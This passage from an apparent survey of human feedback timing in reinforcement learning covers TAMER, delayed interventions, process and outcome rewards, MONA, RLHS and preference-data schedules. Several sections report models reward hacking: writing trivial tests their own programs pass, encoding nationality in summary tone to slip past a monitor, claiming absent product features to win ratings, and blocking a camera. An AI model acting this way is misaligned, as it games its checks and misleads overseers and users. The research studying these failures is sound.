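Knox and Stone dealt with reaction time in TAMER by assuming a distribution of delays. They suppose that each signal refers to a single action and work out how likely each recent action is to be the one. A step's share of the credit is

credit = probability that the delay lies between the time since the step ended and the time since it began

In a later grid-world experiment, where each step lasted about 0.8 seconds, Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer's reaction time was equally likely to be anywhere between 0.15 and 0.40 seconds. If the trainer presses the key 0.25 seconds into a new step, a reaction time under 0.25 seconds means the feedback was for the new step, and a longer one means it was for the previous step. Reaction times from 0.15 to 0.25 seconds make up 40% of the possible range, so the new step gets 40% of the credit and the previous step gets 60%.

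The program then compares the signal with its prediction for this 60:40 mixture and corrects the prediction for each action in proportion to that action's credit. If both predictions are 0 and the signal is +1, a program that corrects a fifth of the error raises its prediction for the previous action by 0.12 and its prediction for the new action by 0.08.

When steps are shorter, a trainer's signal is divided among more of them. In mountain car, a step lasted about 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer responded after a delay of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If the trainer presses the key just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. Tetris was slow enough that the program did not need to divide the signal.

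Knox and Stone admit that a signal will sometimes refer to more than one action, but they expect this to do little harm because credit is spread over recent actions anyway.

### When the person reacts seconds too late

A fixed distribution suits reflexes, but not a supervisor who is distracted, or who sees a small mistake and waits to find out whether the machine will recover. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studied corrective feedback in which a person watches a policy drive, takes over when it goes wrong, and hands back control when it is safe. In the standard method, HG-DAgger, the learner imitates what the person did while in control. If the person takes over just before the car hits a tree, the car learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the road.

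Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of delay alone by having an expert policy supervise a simulated humanoid robot and keeping the amount of expert data equal. HG-DAgger earned an average reward of 4,165 with early interventions, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long delays.

Their remedy, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), asks the person how late each intervention was, on a scale of four levels:

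1. The car had made a minor mistake.
2. It had made a serious mistake that would lead to a crash within ten steps, or had slowed badly or missed a clear opportunity.
3. It was about to crash.
4. It had already crashed, or the person could no longer prevent it.

The level shows how much bad driving the person tolerated before taking over. A stretch of driving that led to a takeover at level 3 was worse than one that a supervisor at level 1 let pass, because the first exceeded a high tolerance and the second stayed within a low one. If the supervisor at level 1 took over and the one at level 3 did not, the levels don't show which stretch was worse, since the more tolerant supervisor may have let worse driving pass.

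LfDI turns these inferences into comparisons and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a cost for each action in each situation. To keep the costs realistic, it also adds random noise to the expert's actions and trains the cost function to output the size of the noise. The final policy is trained to imitate the person wherever the person drove and to keep the cost low everywhere else.

People supervised three simulated driving tasks. The largest difference appeared on a four-lane highway:

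| Method | Distance travelled | Runs that ended in a crash or off the road |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% |
| Adding people's comparisons of clips | 513 | 83% |
| EIL, which does not model delays | 130 | 100% |
| LfDI | 928 | 34% |
| LfDI with imprecise delay levels | 706 | 58% |

EIL, by Spencer and colleagues, learns to avoid the states just before a takeover and treats all other states as good. On the highway it did much worse than plain imitation, so a wrong assumption about timing was more harmful than ignoring timing. LfDI also learned from unsupervised runs, automatically labelling their crashes level 4. Without those runs its distance fell to 833, still much farther than the other methods.

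LfDI's gains were smaller on the other tasks. At a roundabout, it completed 72% of runs, compared with 65% for the best alternative. At an intersection, it completed no more left turns than HG-DAgger but crashed less often. The highway experiment also had the most interventions, over 2,200, which probably favoured LfDI because it learns from their timing.

### Marking the steps or the answer

When a language model solves a problem in writing, the judge has time to read every line, so reaction time no longer matters. The designer still has to choose between a *process reward*, which scores each step, and an *outcome reward*, which scores only the answer. Suppose three pens cost 2 euros and the question is how much twelve pens cost. One solution divides 12 by 3 and multiplies by 2 to get 8. Another subtracts 2 × 2 from 12 and also gets 8. An outcome reward gives both solutions full marks, but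 a competent judge of steps would reject the second.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on school-level problems. Outcome feedback produced correct final answers with fewer labels, but process feedback, or something that approximated it, helped to get sound reasoning as well. They recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere, such as in education, where the steps matter in their own right. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Lightman and colleagues reported a year later in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that step-level supervision can be highly effective for mathematical reasoning.

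People's labels for single steps are expensive, so developers look for substitutes. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) describes one for small models, which scores a solution by the share of its steps that match a worked reference solution. This needs no human judge during training, but a valid solution by a different route could score badly. A more general substitute is a process reward model, a network that estimates the probability that a step is correct, given the problem and the steps so far. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives this reward for a step:

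reward = log(estimated probability that the step is correct)

If the network gives two steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the rewards are the logarithms of those probabilities, −0.11 and −0.22, and their sum is the logarithm of the probabilities' product, 0.72. If the reward were the probability itself, ten obvious filler sentences rated 0.99 each would add 9.9 points to any solution. With the logarithm, they subtract 0.1. The model still has an incentive to leave out steps, because an omitted step subtracts nothing.

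Recent works disagree about whether process or outcome rewards are easier to game. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates process rewards as harder to exploit. *VeriGate* (2026) argues that outcome rewards are hard to exploit if the answer checker is trustworthy, whereas a process reward model is a learned network that can be biased and that the policy can learn to fool. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also warns that a model rewarded for plausible steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

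Both positions can be right because they concern different kinds of cheating. An answer checker cannot detect that the second pen calculation makes no sense. A process reward model might, but it might also approve a fluent mistake that the checker would catch. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) therefore proposes rewarding a right answer only if every step also passes verification. A model could then earn the reward by cheating only if it got past both checks.

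*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also presents process rewards as a form of potential-based shaping, with the share of valid steps as the potential, and concludes that they leave the best policy unchanged. That is true only under the conditions of the shaping theorem, and simply adding up a process reward model's scores violates those conditions. Even when the conditions are met, the goal is still only a correct final answer, so the nonsensical pen calculation would count as one of the best solutions.

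The clearest demonstration of gaming comes from an experiment in which the steps affected one another. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step programming tasks. The model first wrote ten tests for the program it was about to write. A second, fixed language model gave a step-level reward for tests that were valid and correct, but did not check whether they covered the whole task. The first model then wrote the program and was rewarded for how many of its own tests the program passed, with a small penalty for long code.

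After about 500 training steps, the model was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a task that asked for a sorted list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the input unchanged. The tests were correct and the program passed them, so the model scored well on both the tests and the program, even though the program could not sort a list. Rewarding the model for passing its own tests had taught it to write tests that were easy to pass.

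### MONA: approve each step in advance

Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking: the learner gets a high return in a way its designers would not want, using at least two steps that are each insufficient on their own. Their remedy, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), cuts the link between the steps. Each step is trained only on

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Gamma is 0, as in TAMER. In practice, the program cuts every recorded run into single steps and treats each one as a complete task. A high score for the program can then no longer make trivial tests more likely. A step can be long, such as a whole program, and training still adjusts all the tokens within it together.

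The learner can still act with the future in mind, but the foresight has to come from the overseer. In the corridor, if the overseer calculates returns with gamma at 0.9, stepping forward first leads to a return of 8.1 and stepping back leads to 7.29. A myopic robot that receives these numbers as approval will step forward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in general, approval that reflects the best policy's returns produces a best policy, and approval that reflects an expert's returns produces a policy at least as good as the expert's.

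The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in the programming task, using the same rewards for both and ten runs of each. MONA received less of the measured reward, as expected, because it does not optimise for the total. But its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests that the model had not written, and they sorted a list when that was the task. The set-up was partly artificial, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

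The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average a reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

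MONA reached roughly that limit. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it, although its summaries almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for some nationalities than for others, and to use that tone when making the decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score fell sharply, while MONA's stayed about the same.

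The monitor seems to have contributed little. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results were much the same. The model apparently tended not to mention nationality even before training. The loan result therefore supports cutting the link between steps, but provides little evidence about how good the overseer's approval has to be.

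A third experiment varied the quality of the approval. In a small grid, a simulated robot had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the run when it detected the box falling in. The robot could collect a second reward by first pushing another box in front of the camera. The approval came from the returns of a policy that did the task as intended, with varying amounts of random noise. With accurate approval, MONA pushed in one box, while learners that looked many steps ahead learned to block the camera. As the noise grew, MONA failed at the task more often. A learner that planned a few steps ahead could still do the task without blocking the camera, but someone would have to find the right number of steps, and in a real task nobody knows how many steps a hack would take.

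A fourth experiment, with models bidding against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to produce collusion, but the models only tried colluding and then went back to bidding up to their limits.

MONA does not protect against a hack that fits into a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Flattering a user in one chatbot reply is also a single-step hack, as is any action that persuades the overseer of benefits it won't bring. Designers therefore have to keep the steps small enough to judge, which may be hard with very capable systems.

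MONA's other drawback is that it can make a system less capable. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later thought brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move, so a system trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought monitoring and fixing bad rewards was enough for those systems. They developed MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer evaluate.

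### RLHS: judge after the consequences

MONA depends on an overseer who can tell in advance whether a step will turn out well. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that people do this badly when a chatbot advises them. A rating at the end of a conversation reflects what the person expects to happen, and the chatbot can raise those expectations without improving the result. Training on such ratings therefore rewards the chatbot for making a good impression.

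Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, postpones the judgement:

1. A user describes a need, and the chatbot gives advice.
2. The user makes a decision, such as which television to buy.
3. A *world model*, a program that predicts events, simulates what happens next.
4. A judge who has seen both the conversation and the outcome says which of two such conversations was better.
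5. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices with a standard method, either with a reward model or with direct preference optimisation.

The world model does not base its prediction on the chatbot's claims. Its prediction about a television may be wrong, but the chatbot can't make it less accurate by exaggerating.

Liang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for looking further ahead. If the judge sees N steps of consequences and rewards lie between a minimum and a maximum, the unseen remainder can change the comparison by at most

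gamma^(N+1) × (maximum − minimum) ÷ (1 − gamma)

With gamma at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 if the judge sees only the present step, 3.1 if they also see the next ten and 0.05 if they see the next fifty. It covers only consequences beyond the judge's horizon and assumes that the judge sees the earlier ones correctly.

In the main experiment, a chatbot helped customers choose among three products whose features only the chatbot could see. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the judge and the world model, so no human feedback went into the training. Each dataset had 10,000 training comparisons. The researchers scored each outcome by its *true utility*: −1 if the product lacked the feature the customer required, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, if a customer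 needed an 8K television and paid $1,860 for one when the cheapest cost $1,438, the score would be 0.77.

When the judge rated conversations immediately, a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. The chatbot had learned to say that products had features they lacked. When the judge rated with hindsight about whether the purchase met the requirement, utility rose to 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the small chatbot model also served as the world model, which supports the claim that the simulation does not need to be very accurate. Tests with restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern.

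Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with one of two trained chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. Each person rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
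|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were nearly the same, so a company that collected only these would have no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. Among users of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first rating did not correlate significantly with true utility.

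The differences are large, but the study covered only ten shopping scenarios with prepared answers, and nobody spent their own money. It also tested the finished chatbots on people rather than training one on people's hindsight. To check the simulated judge, the researchers had 30 people evaluate each of ten training scenarios, and the majority agreed with the language model on all ten.

The extra resources needed are mainly computing power. The 70-billion-parameter judge needed four graphics processors, while training the chatbot needed only one, and generating a full dataset took more than two days. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect. Simulating the results of career advice would mean covering years, whereas a shopping simulation involves looking up one feature.

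### Foresight against hindsight

Liang and colleagues want the judge to see the consequences, but Farquhar and colleagues say that approval must not depend on them. In discussing RLHS, they agree that hindsight can reduce flattery, which is a single-step hack, but they expect it to bring back multi-step hacks.

A test of this in the loan task changed only the source of the approval for the summary. A fixed model read the summary and decided on the loan, and the score for that decision replaced the rating of the summary as the approval. The learner was still myopic, but it again learned to hide the nationality in the summary's tone, because a gloomy summary made the fixed model more likely to reject the loan. Changing the nationality again affected the decisions.

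This result does not show that RLHS fails in its own setting, where facts such as whether a television has 8K resolution don't depend on how the chatbot describes them. In the loan task, the outcome score itself was faulty because it rewarded decisions based on nationality. Hindsight corrects a judge's mistaken forecast, but it can't correct a bad measure of success, and it rewards the learner for exploiting it.

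A milder version of this problem did appear in the shop. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight recommended a $950 model and didn't mention a suitable one for $770. The customer bought the more expensive model, which gave a true utility of 0.81, and the simulated outcome showed only that it had adjustable racks. Liang and colleagues attribute such omissions to the judge learning nothing about the products the customer did not buy. They also tested a version in which the judge sees information about all the products, but real customers rarely find out about the alternatives.

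Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer imagines how they would finish the task themselves and approves only steps that would help. In the next, the overseer predicts how useful a step will be when the learner continues, which allows plans that the overseer could recognise as good but not carry out. In a less safe method, the overseer completes the task in a simulator and judges the result. This is close to RLHS, and its weakness is that the learner may steer the overseer into unknowingly completing a hack, much as the chatbot steered the customer to the more expensive dishwasher. In the least safe, the overseer runs the whole task for real and uses the final reward, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

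A better forecaster does not necessarily solve the problem. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who consults a prediction market about each loan summary. The traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and bid up the price without revealing why. The overseer would then rely on this accurate forecast and approve the hack.

MONA would do no better in the shop if the approval were the customer's first rating, because the false claim about 8K resolution is a single step and the customer likes it. But a judge who could read the product table would catch the lie immediately, without simulating anything. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, the immediate judge saw only the conversation and any displayed prices, while the hindsight judge also learned a fact about the product. Their results therefore combine the effect of judging later with the effect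 of knowing more. If a designer can give the judge the missing facts in advance, some of the benefit of hindsight may be available without training the learner on outcomes.

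## At which stage of training feedback does most

The timing of feedback also matters over a whole training run. A developer can collect judgements once, in advance, or keep collecting them on whatever the learner currently does. The judgements can come early or late in the run. People eventually stop giving feedback, and the developer has to decide what the learner trains on after that. Experiments often change several of these things at once. For instance, starting feedback earlier usually means giving more of it.

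### How often to correct a robot arm

Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022), in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, varied how often a programmed teacher checked the movements of simulated robot arms learning to reach a target. If a checked movement had taken the hand away from the target, the learner undid it and tried another. This feedback corrected mistakes during exploration and was not part of the reward, which was 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise. The researchers tested five arms with two to seven moving joints and eleven checking rates, from 0 to 99% of movements, with 20 learners for each combination.

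No rate of checking was best throughout training. With the four-joint arm of the small humanoid robot NAO, frequent checks helped early. When the fastest learners had just begun to hit half the targets, the failure rate with 99% checks was about 50 percentage points lower than without a teacher. By the end, the best failure rate with 99% checks was 3 points higher than without a teacher. The pattern reversed with the seven-joint industrial arm. When its fastest learners missed only 10% of targets, the failure rate with 99% checks was 81 points higher than without a teacher. By the end, it was 2 points lower with 99% checks and 7 points lower with 50% checks.

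Harnack and colleagues suspect that a teacher who catches nearly every mistake makes training too easy, because the learner rarely experiences the positions that follow a mistake and must cope with them alone in the test. The best early rates reduced an untrained arm's failures by only about 5% to 22%. This range could help a designer choose a starting rate, though the researchers derived it from the same five arms. In one trial with a two-joint arm, they raised the rate of checks from zero to 50% and then to 99%. This combined the fast early learning of the unaided arm with the better final results of the closely supervised one.

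### Training on after the person leaves

A person who rates a learner for ten minutes leaves behind a record of ratings. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, used this record to continue training. They recruited 50 adults who did not know the tasks or the algorithm. The learners had to bowl, find treasure in a maze, or catch a fleeing opponent in a maze. In the mazes, success earned 10 points and every step cost 1. The method works as follows:

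1. While the learner acts, the person moves the mouse over a scale, which gives a continuous rating at every step without any clicking.
2. The program matches each rating to what the learner did slightly earlier, 1 second before in the mazes and 2 seconds before in bowling.
3. It adds the rating to the task's reward and trains the policy on the sum, with gamma at 0.99.
4. Meanwhile, a second network learns to predict the person's rating from what the learner sees and does.
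5. When the person leaves, the network's predictions replace the ratings, and training continues for another ten minutes.

In the mazes, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same algorithm trained only on the task's reward, and it matched that algorithm's performance in half the time. It also beat an updated version of Deep TAMER. In bowling, all the methods did about equally well.

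The ratings seem to have helped partly by improving early exploration. After two minutes of feedback from the 15 people who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, learners explored the treasure maze faster than unguided ones. The unguided learners caught up in exploration later in training.

It is less clear how much the imitation of the rater contributed. Zhang and colleagues show that the imitation gave sensible ratings to runs it had not seen, but they did not compare their learner with one that received ten minutes of human ratings and then continued on the task's reward alone.

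### When a rater's standards drift

Like Deep TAMER, the imitation assumes that a person's standards stay the same during a session. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) found nearly identical moments in the GUIDE study, at least 100 time steps apart, that had received very different ratings. Ji and Chen think people reward any attempt at first and later expect the learner to head for the goal, which fits the earlier evidence that feedback depends on the learner's skill. The differences could also come from lapses of attention, which the comparison does not rule out.

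Drift in a person's ratings can make the network rank behaviors in the wrong order. Suppose a person initially rates standing still at 0.2 and exploring at 0.6, then becomes stricter and rates them at −0.3 and 0.1. If the learner mostly stands still early and mostly explores late, the average rating will be close to 0.2 for standing still and close to 0.1 for exploring. A network fitted to these ratings would score standing still higher, although the person always rated exploring higher.

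Pref-GUIDE handles raters who become stricter over time by comparing only ratings from about the same time. It takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover 5 seconds, and forms all 45 possible pairs. The behaviour with the higher rating in each pair counts as preferred, but a difference of less than 5% of the scale counts as a tie. It then fits a reward model to the pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula. If the person becomes stricter about everything, both ratings in a pair fall together and the comparison stays the same. The method cannot correct for a change in which behaviour the person prefers, because early and late pairs would then contradict each other.

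A second version also combines different people's ratings, by fitting a separate reward model to each person's ratings, having all 50 models vote on each pair, and training a final reward model on the share of votes.

Ji and Chen restarted the saved GUIDE learners from the moment the person left and trained them for another 50 minutes in the mazes and 15 in bowling, without collecting new ratings. Any difference in results therefore came from what replaced the person's feedback. With ratings from the 15 people who had scored highest on the cognitive tests, the single-person version of Pref-GUIDE beat GUIDE on all three tasks. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure maze. The voting version did best, and in both mazes it beat a detailed reward written by experts.

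In the mazes, voting used more than eight hours of ratings, whereas the single-person version used ten minutes. The extra data does not fully explain voting's success, because fitting one model to everyone's pooled data worked less well than voting in the mazes. Removing either the 5-second window or the rule for ties made the single-person version worse.

### Fixed or fresh answers for language models

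The cheapest way to train a language model on feedback is to use a fixed set of comparisons between answers, which other models may have written. The alternative is to judge new answers from the model being trained, called *on-policy* data. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two, using a large preference model in place of human judges. With the fixed set, the language model was trained directly on the large preference model's choices between stored answers. With on-policy data, a smaller preference model was first trained on those same choices, then compared new answers as the language model wrote them.

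On all four datasets, fresh answers led to higher peak quality than fixed data, as rated by the large preference model, and generally to better quality for the same drift from the starting model. Greater variety did not explain the gap. When Tang and colleagues trained a new model on all the comparisons from a fresh run in shuffled order, it did little better than a model trained on the original fixed data, except on one dataset. Light shuffling did no harm, so the answers only have to come from a roughly current version of the model.

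This is evidence for judging new answers, but not for collecting new human labels, since the smaller preference model never received any. That model became less accurate as the language model moved away from the stored answers, and new human labels might help at that point.

Fresh answers are not always better. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two rounds, using every order of fixed and fresh data. An automatic judge, PairRM, labelled all the comparisons. The results are win rates against reference answers on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, adjusted for length:

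| First round | Second round | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Fixed | Fixed | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Fixed | Fresh | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Fresh | Fixed | 36.4% | about 22% | 5.7% |
| Fresh | Fresh | 44.5% | about 19% | 5.6% |

Llama-3, which had already been through instruction training, did best with fresh data in both rounds. Zephyr gained most from fixed data followed by fresh data, and scored about 11 points lower when the order was reversed. Phi-2 hardly improved under any schedule. Sun and colleagues propose that a model first needs varied answers to learn what the judge prefers, and later needs high-quality answers to refine its behaviour. A weak model's own answers may not be varied or good enough.

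*InCo-DPO* (2025) supports this explanation. It reports that a base model, Mistral, learned more from pairs of answers by a much stronger model than from pairs of its own, while two instruction-tuned models learned more from their own. In *CroCo* (2026), training EuroLLM-9B on answers from a smaller model raised its results by at most 1.7 points and often not at all, much less than training on its own answers did.

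The type of task may matter too. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) finds that fresh data helps mainly where answers are objectively right or wrong, as in mathematics, and makes little difference to open-ended tasks such as creative writing. That is hard to reconcile with Llama-3's results, where two rounds of fresh data beat two rounds of fixed data by almost 17 points on AlpacaEval, which consists largely of open-ended requests. The benefit probably depends on the model's starting point as well as on the task.

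### Preferences during pretraining

Developers usually add feedback after *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. By then the model has learned from a lot of text that people would not want it to imitate. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried to introduce preferences from the start. They scored the training text with automatic tools, rather than with ratings from people, to detect offensive language, personal information and badly formatted Python code.

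The study's most successful method put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code, depending on its score. The model still learned from all the text, but users could prompt it with the "good" marker to get better output. In a model with 124 million parameters, this reduced the average offensiveness score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The score for personal information was 0.0013 when the markers appeared throughout training and 0.0018 when they appeared only in the second half. The gap was larger when they appeared only in the last tenth.

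Starting earlier also meant marking more text, so the experiment cannot show that early feedback helps more than the same amount given late. Korbak and colleagues link the result to the quantity of feedback.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared different starting points for adding safety data to the training of a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens of text. Before the starting point, the model trained only on text that an automatic filter had rated safe. The researchers then added harmful material that another model had rewritten with explanations of the danger, along with examples of refusals. They started this after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never, and in some runs they also added warning markers. With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% produced the safest models straight after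 pretraining, and starting at 20% worked best after further training on harmless mathematics problems. When the program used the warning markers to discard risky continuations during generation, starting at 0% worked best.

Starting earlier again meant training on more safety data. Sam and colleagues conclude that timing matters in addition to quantity, because the models with the most safety data were not always the safest. But quantity alone could explain this if a moderate amount worked better than a small or very large one.

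A small amount of training text added late can have nearly as much effect as a much larger amount spread throughout training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added machine-written documents about AI systems behaving well to the training text of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They tested the models on thousands of scenarios that offered a choice between an acceptable and a harmful action. When the documents appeared throughout training, the models chose the harmful action 13.2% of the time after instruction and preference training. When the documents appeared only in an extra stage at the end, with about a tenth as many tokens, the figure was 15.2%. The late documents therefore had a much larger effect per token. But each condition had only one training run, and the documents described good behaviour in general rather than judging anything the learner had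 done.

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026) used judgements of the learner's own writing during pretraining. Their program cuts off a document and collects several continuations, including the original text, a rewrite by a stronger model and the learner's own attempts. A judge model scores them, and the learner trains to prefer the best to the worst. At first the original or the rewrite usually wins, but the learner's attempts start to win as they improve. Training therefore shifts automatically from fixed to fresh data, the order that worked for Zephyr. The method improved factuality by 36.2% and safety by 18.5% over ordinary continued pretraining when applied to an already pretrained model with 1.4 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues did not show that the same judgements would have achieved less after pretraining.

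### Separating stage from amount

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, copied a partly trained model with one billion parameters and finished each copy's pretraining on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, such as web pages, mathematics, or harmful requests with unsafe drafts and critiques of them. All the copies then received the same instruction training, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and then the same preference training for general helpfulness.

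After instruction training, the web and safety copies refused about equally often. Preference training then reduced refusals by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy. To test the effect of order, Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders. The safety text limited the drop in refusals only if it came last. This effect almost disappeared when the final stretch was only a few ten-thousandths as long as the earlier training, so adding a little safety text late may have little effect on a model already trained on trillions of tokens. The study measured refusals with a keyword search, which a second automatic classifier largely confirmed, and collected no human judgements of the models.

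Of these experiments on training stage, only GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE used ratings from people watching a learner train, and neither varied when people gave them. A test could randomly assign people to rate for ten minutes at the start, in the middle or at the end of a 30-minute run, or for one minute in every three. Other groups would rate for only five minutes at one of these stages. Comparing groups that rated for the same number of minutes would show the effect of stage, and comparing five minutes with ten at the same stage would show the effect of amount. Every learner would train for the full 30 minutes and update its policy in equally large steps throughout, since many training programs use smaller steps towards the end.

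People who rate late in training would still see more skilled behaviour than people who rate early, so the test would also need a group of learners that trains late on recordings and ratings from early learners. If this group did worse than late learners with live ratings, the benefit would come from rating the learner's current behaviour, not from the late stage itself. The equivalent test for language models would give the same human comparisons to some copies of a model early in training and to others late, keeping the other training data the same. Another copy would receive an equal number of new comparisons of its own answers.

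## What praise, punishment and silence teach a reward maximiser

A trainer watching a learner can praise it, punish it or do nothing. Programs usually record these responses as +1, −1 and 0, which makes punishment the exact opposite of praise and silence the midpoint. People do not use the three responses so evenly, and the imbalance greatly affects what a learner that maximises reward will learn.

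### More praise than punishment

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. People sent rewards between −1 and 1 by dragging the mouse up or down, and could click on an object to show that a reward was about that object. Sophie learned by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.75. The robot ignored the object clicks, but the researchers used them to see what people meant. All but one of the participants taught Sophie the task.

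On average, 69.8% of a person's rewards were positive. The robot's improvement doesn't fully explain this, because most participants already praised more than they punished in the first quarter of the session, well before the robot was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people were trying to motivate the robot, and several participants said they thought it would learn better from praise. Alternatively, people may have given up on punishment because a Q-learning robot doesn't visibly react to it. If people want to encourage the robot, a designer can give them a separate button for that. Cederborg and colleagues cite later work by Thomaz and Breazeal in which such a button reduced the use of rewards as encouragement. If people give up on punishment because they see no effect, the robot could respond to it by undoing its last action, which Thomaz and colleagues planned to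 try.

People also rewarded actions that had not happened yet. The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but 15 of the 18 participants rewarded the bowl or tray while it was still empty on the shelf. Such a reward makes sense only as a hint to pick the object up. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object rewards to the object the robot had just used. A standard reinforcement learner wrongly credits these anticipatory rewards to past actions. If Sophie has just turned towards the shelf, praise meant as "take the bowl" raises the value of turning towards the shelf, whether or not Sophie then takes the bowl.

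The participants changed their approach as they learned how the robot worked. Thomaz and colleagues had expected feedback to decline, but the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training. In interviews, people said they realised their feedback was helping even when the robot showed no immediate response. Many also stopped clicking on objects once they noticed that it made no difference. The rise in feedback was poorly timed for Q-learning, which benefits more from early rewards than from late ones.

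Knox and Stone found an even stronger preference for praise when they added up the signals from 27 people who had trained TAMER to play Tetris and 19 who had trained it to drive the mountain car. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave more praise than punishment.

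### Why praise can keep a learner from its goal

Knox and Stone use the term *positive circuit* for a loop of behaviour that a learner can repeat and whose total reward is above zero. Suppose a robot needs 19 steps to reach a goal that ends the run, and the trainer gives it 1 point for each step along the route. Somewhere on the way there is also a loop worth an average of 0.5 points per step, perhaps because the trainer praises a step forward and says nothing about the step back. If every step of the loop is worth 0.5, the two returns are

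circling for ever = 0.5 ÷ (1 − gamma)

walking to the goal = (1 − gamma^19) ÷ (1 − gamma)

With gamma at 0.99, circling returns 50 and walking to the goal returns 17.4. With gamma at 0.7, circling returns 1.7 and walking returns 3.3. Circling returns more when gamma^19 is greater than 0.5, which means gamma is above about 0.964.

A large reward at the goal could make reaching it better than circling, but with gamma at 0.99 the last step would have to earn about 40 points instead of 1. With gamma at 1, no finite reward would be enough, because the return from circling is infinite. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem by making the added rewards around any loop cancel, but a trainer with a "good" key and a "bad" key can't be expected to give rewards that cancel this way.

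To see how often real feedback creates this problem, Knox and Stone took reward models fitted to the signals of the 19 mountain car trainers and stopped updating them. A reinforcement learning program then trained on each model with 15 values of the discount factor, gamma. Each training session lasted 4,000 runs, and a run ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top. Over the last 500 runs, performance was the worst possible for all 19 models with gamma at 1 and for 18 of them with gamma at 0.99. Yet for every model, the program earned more predicted human reward per run with gamma at 1 than at 0. Knox and Stone watched the cars trained on five of the models with gamma at 1, and all five were going round in circles.

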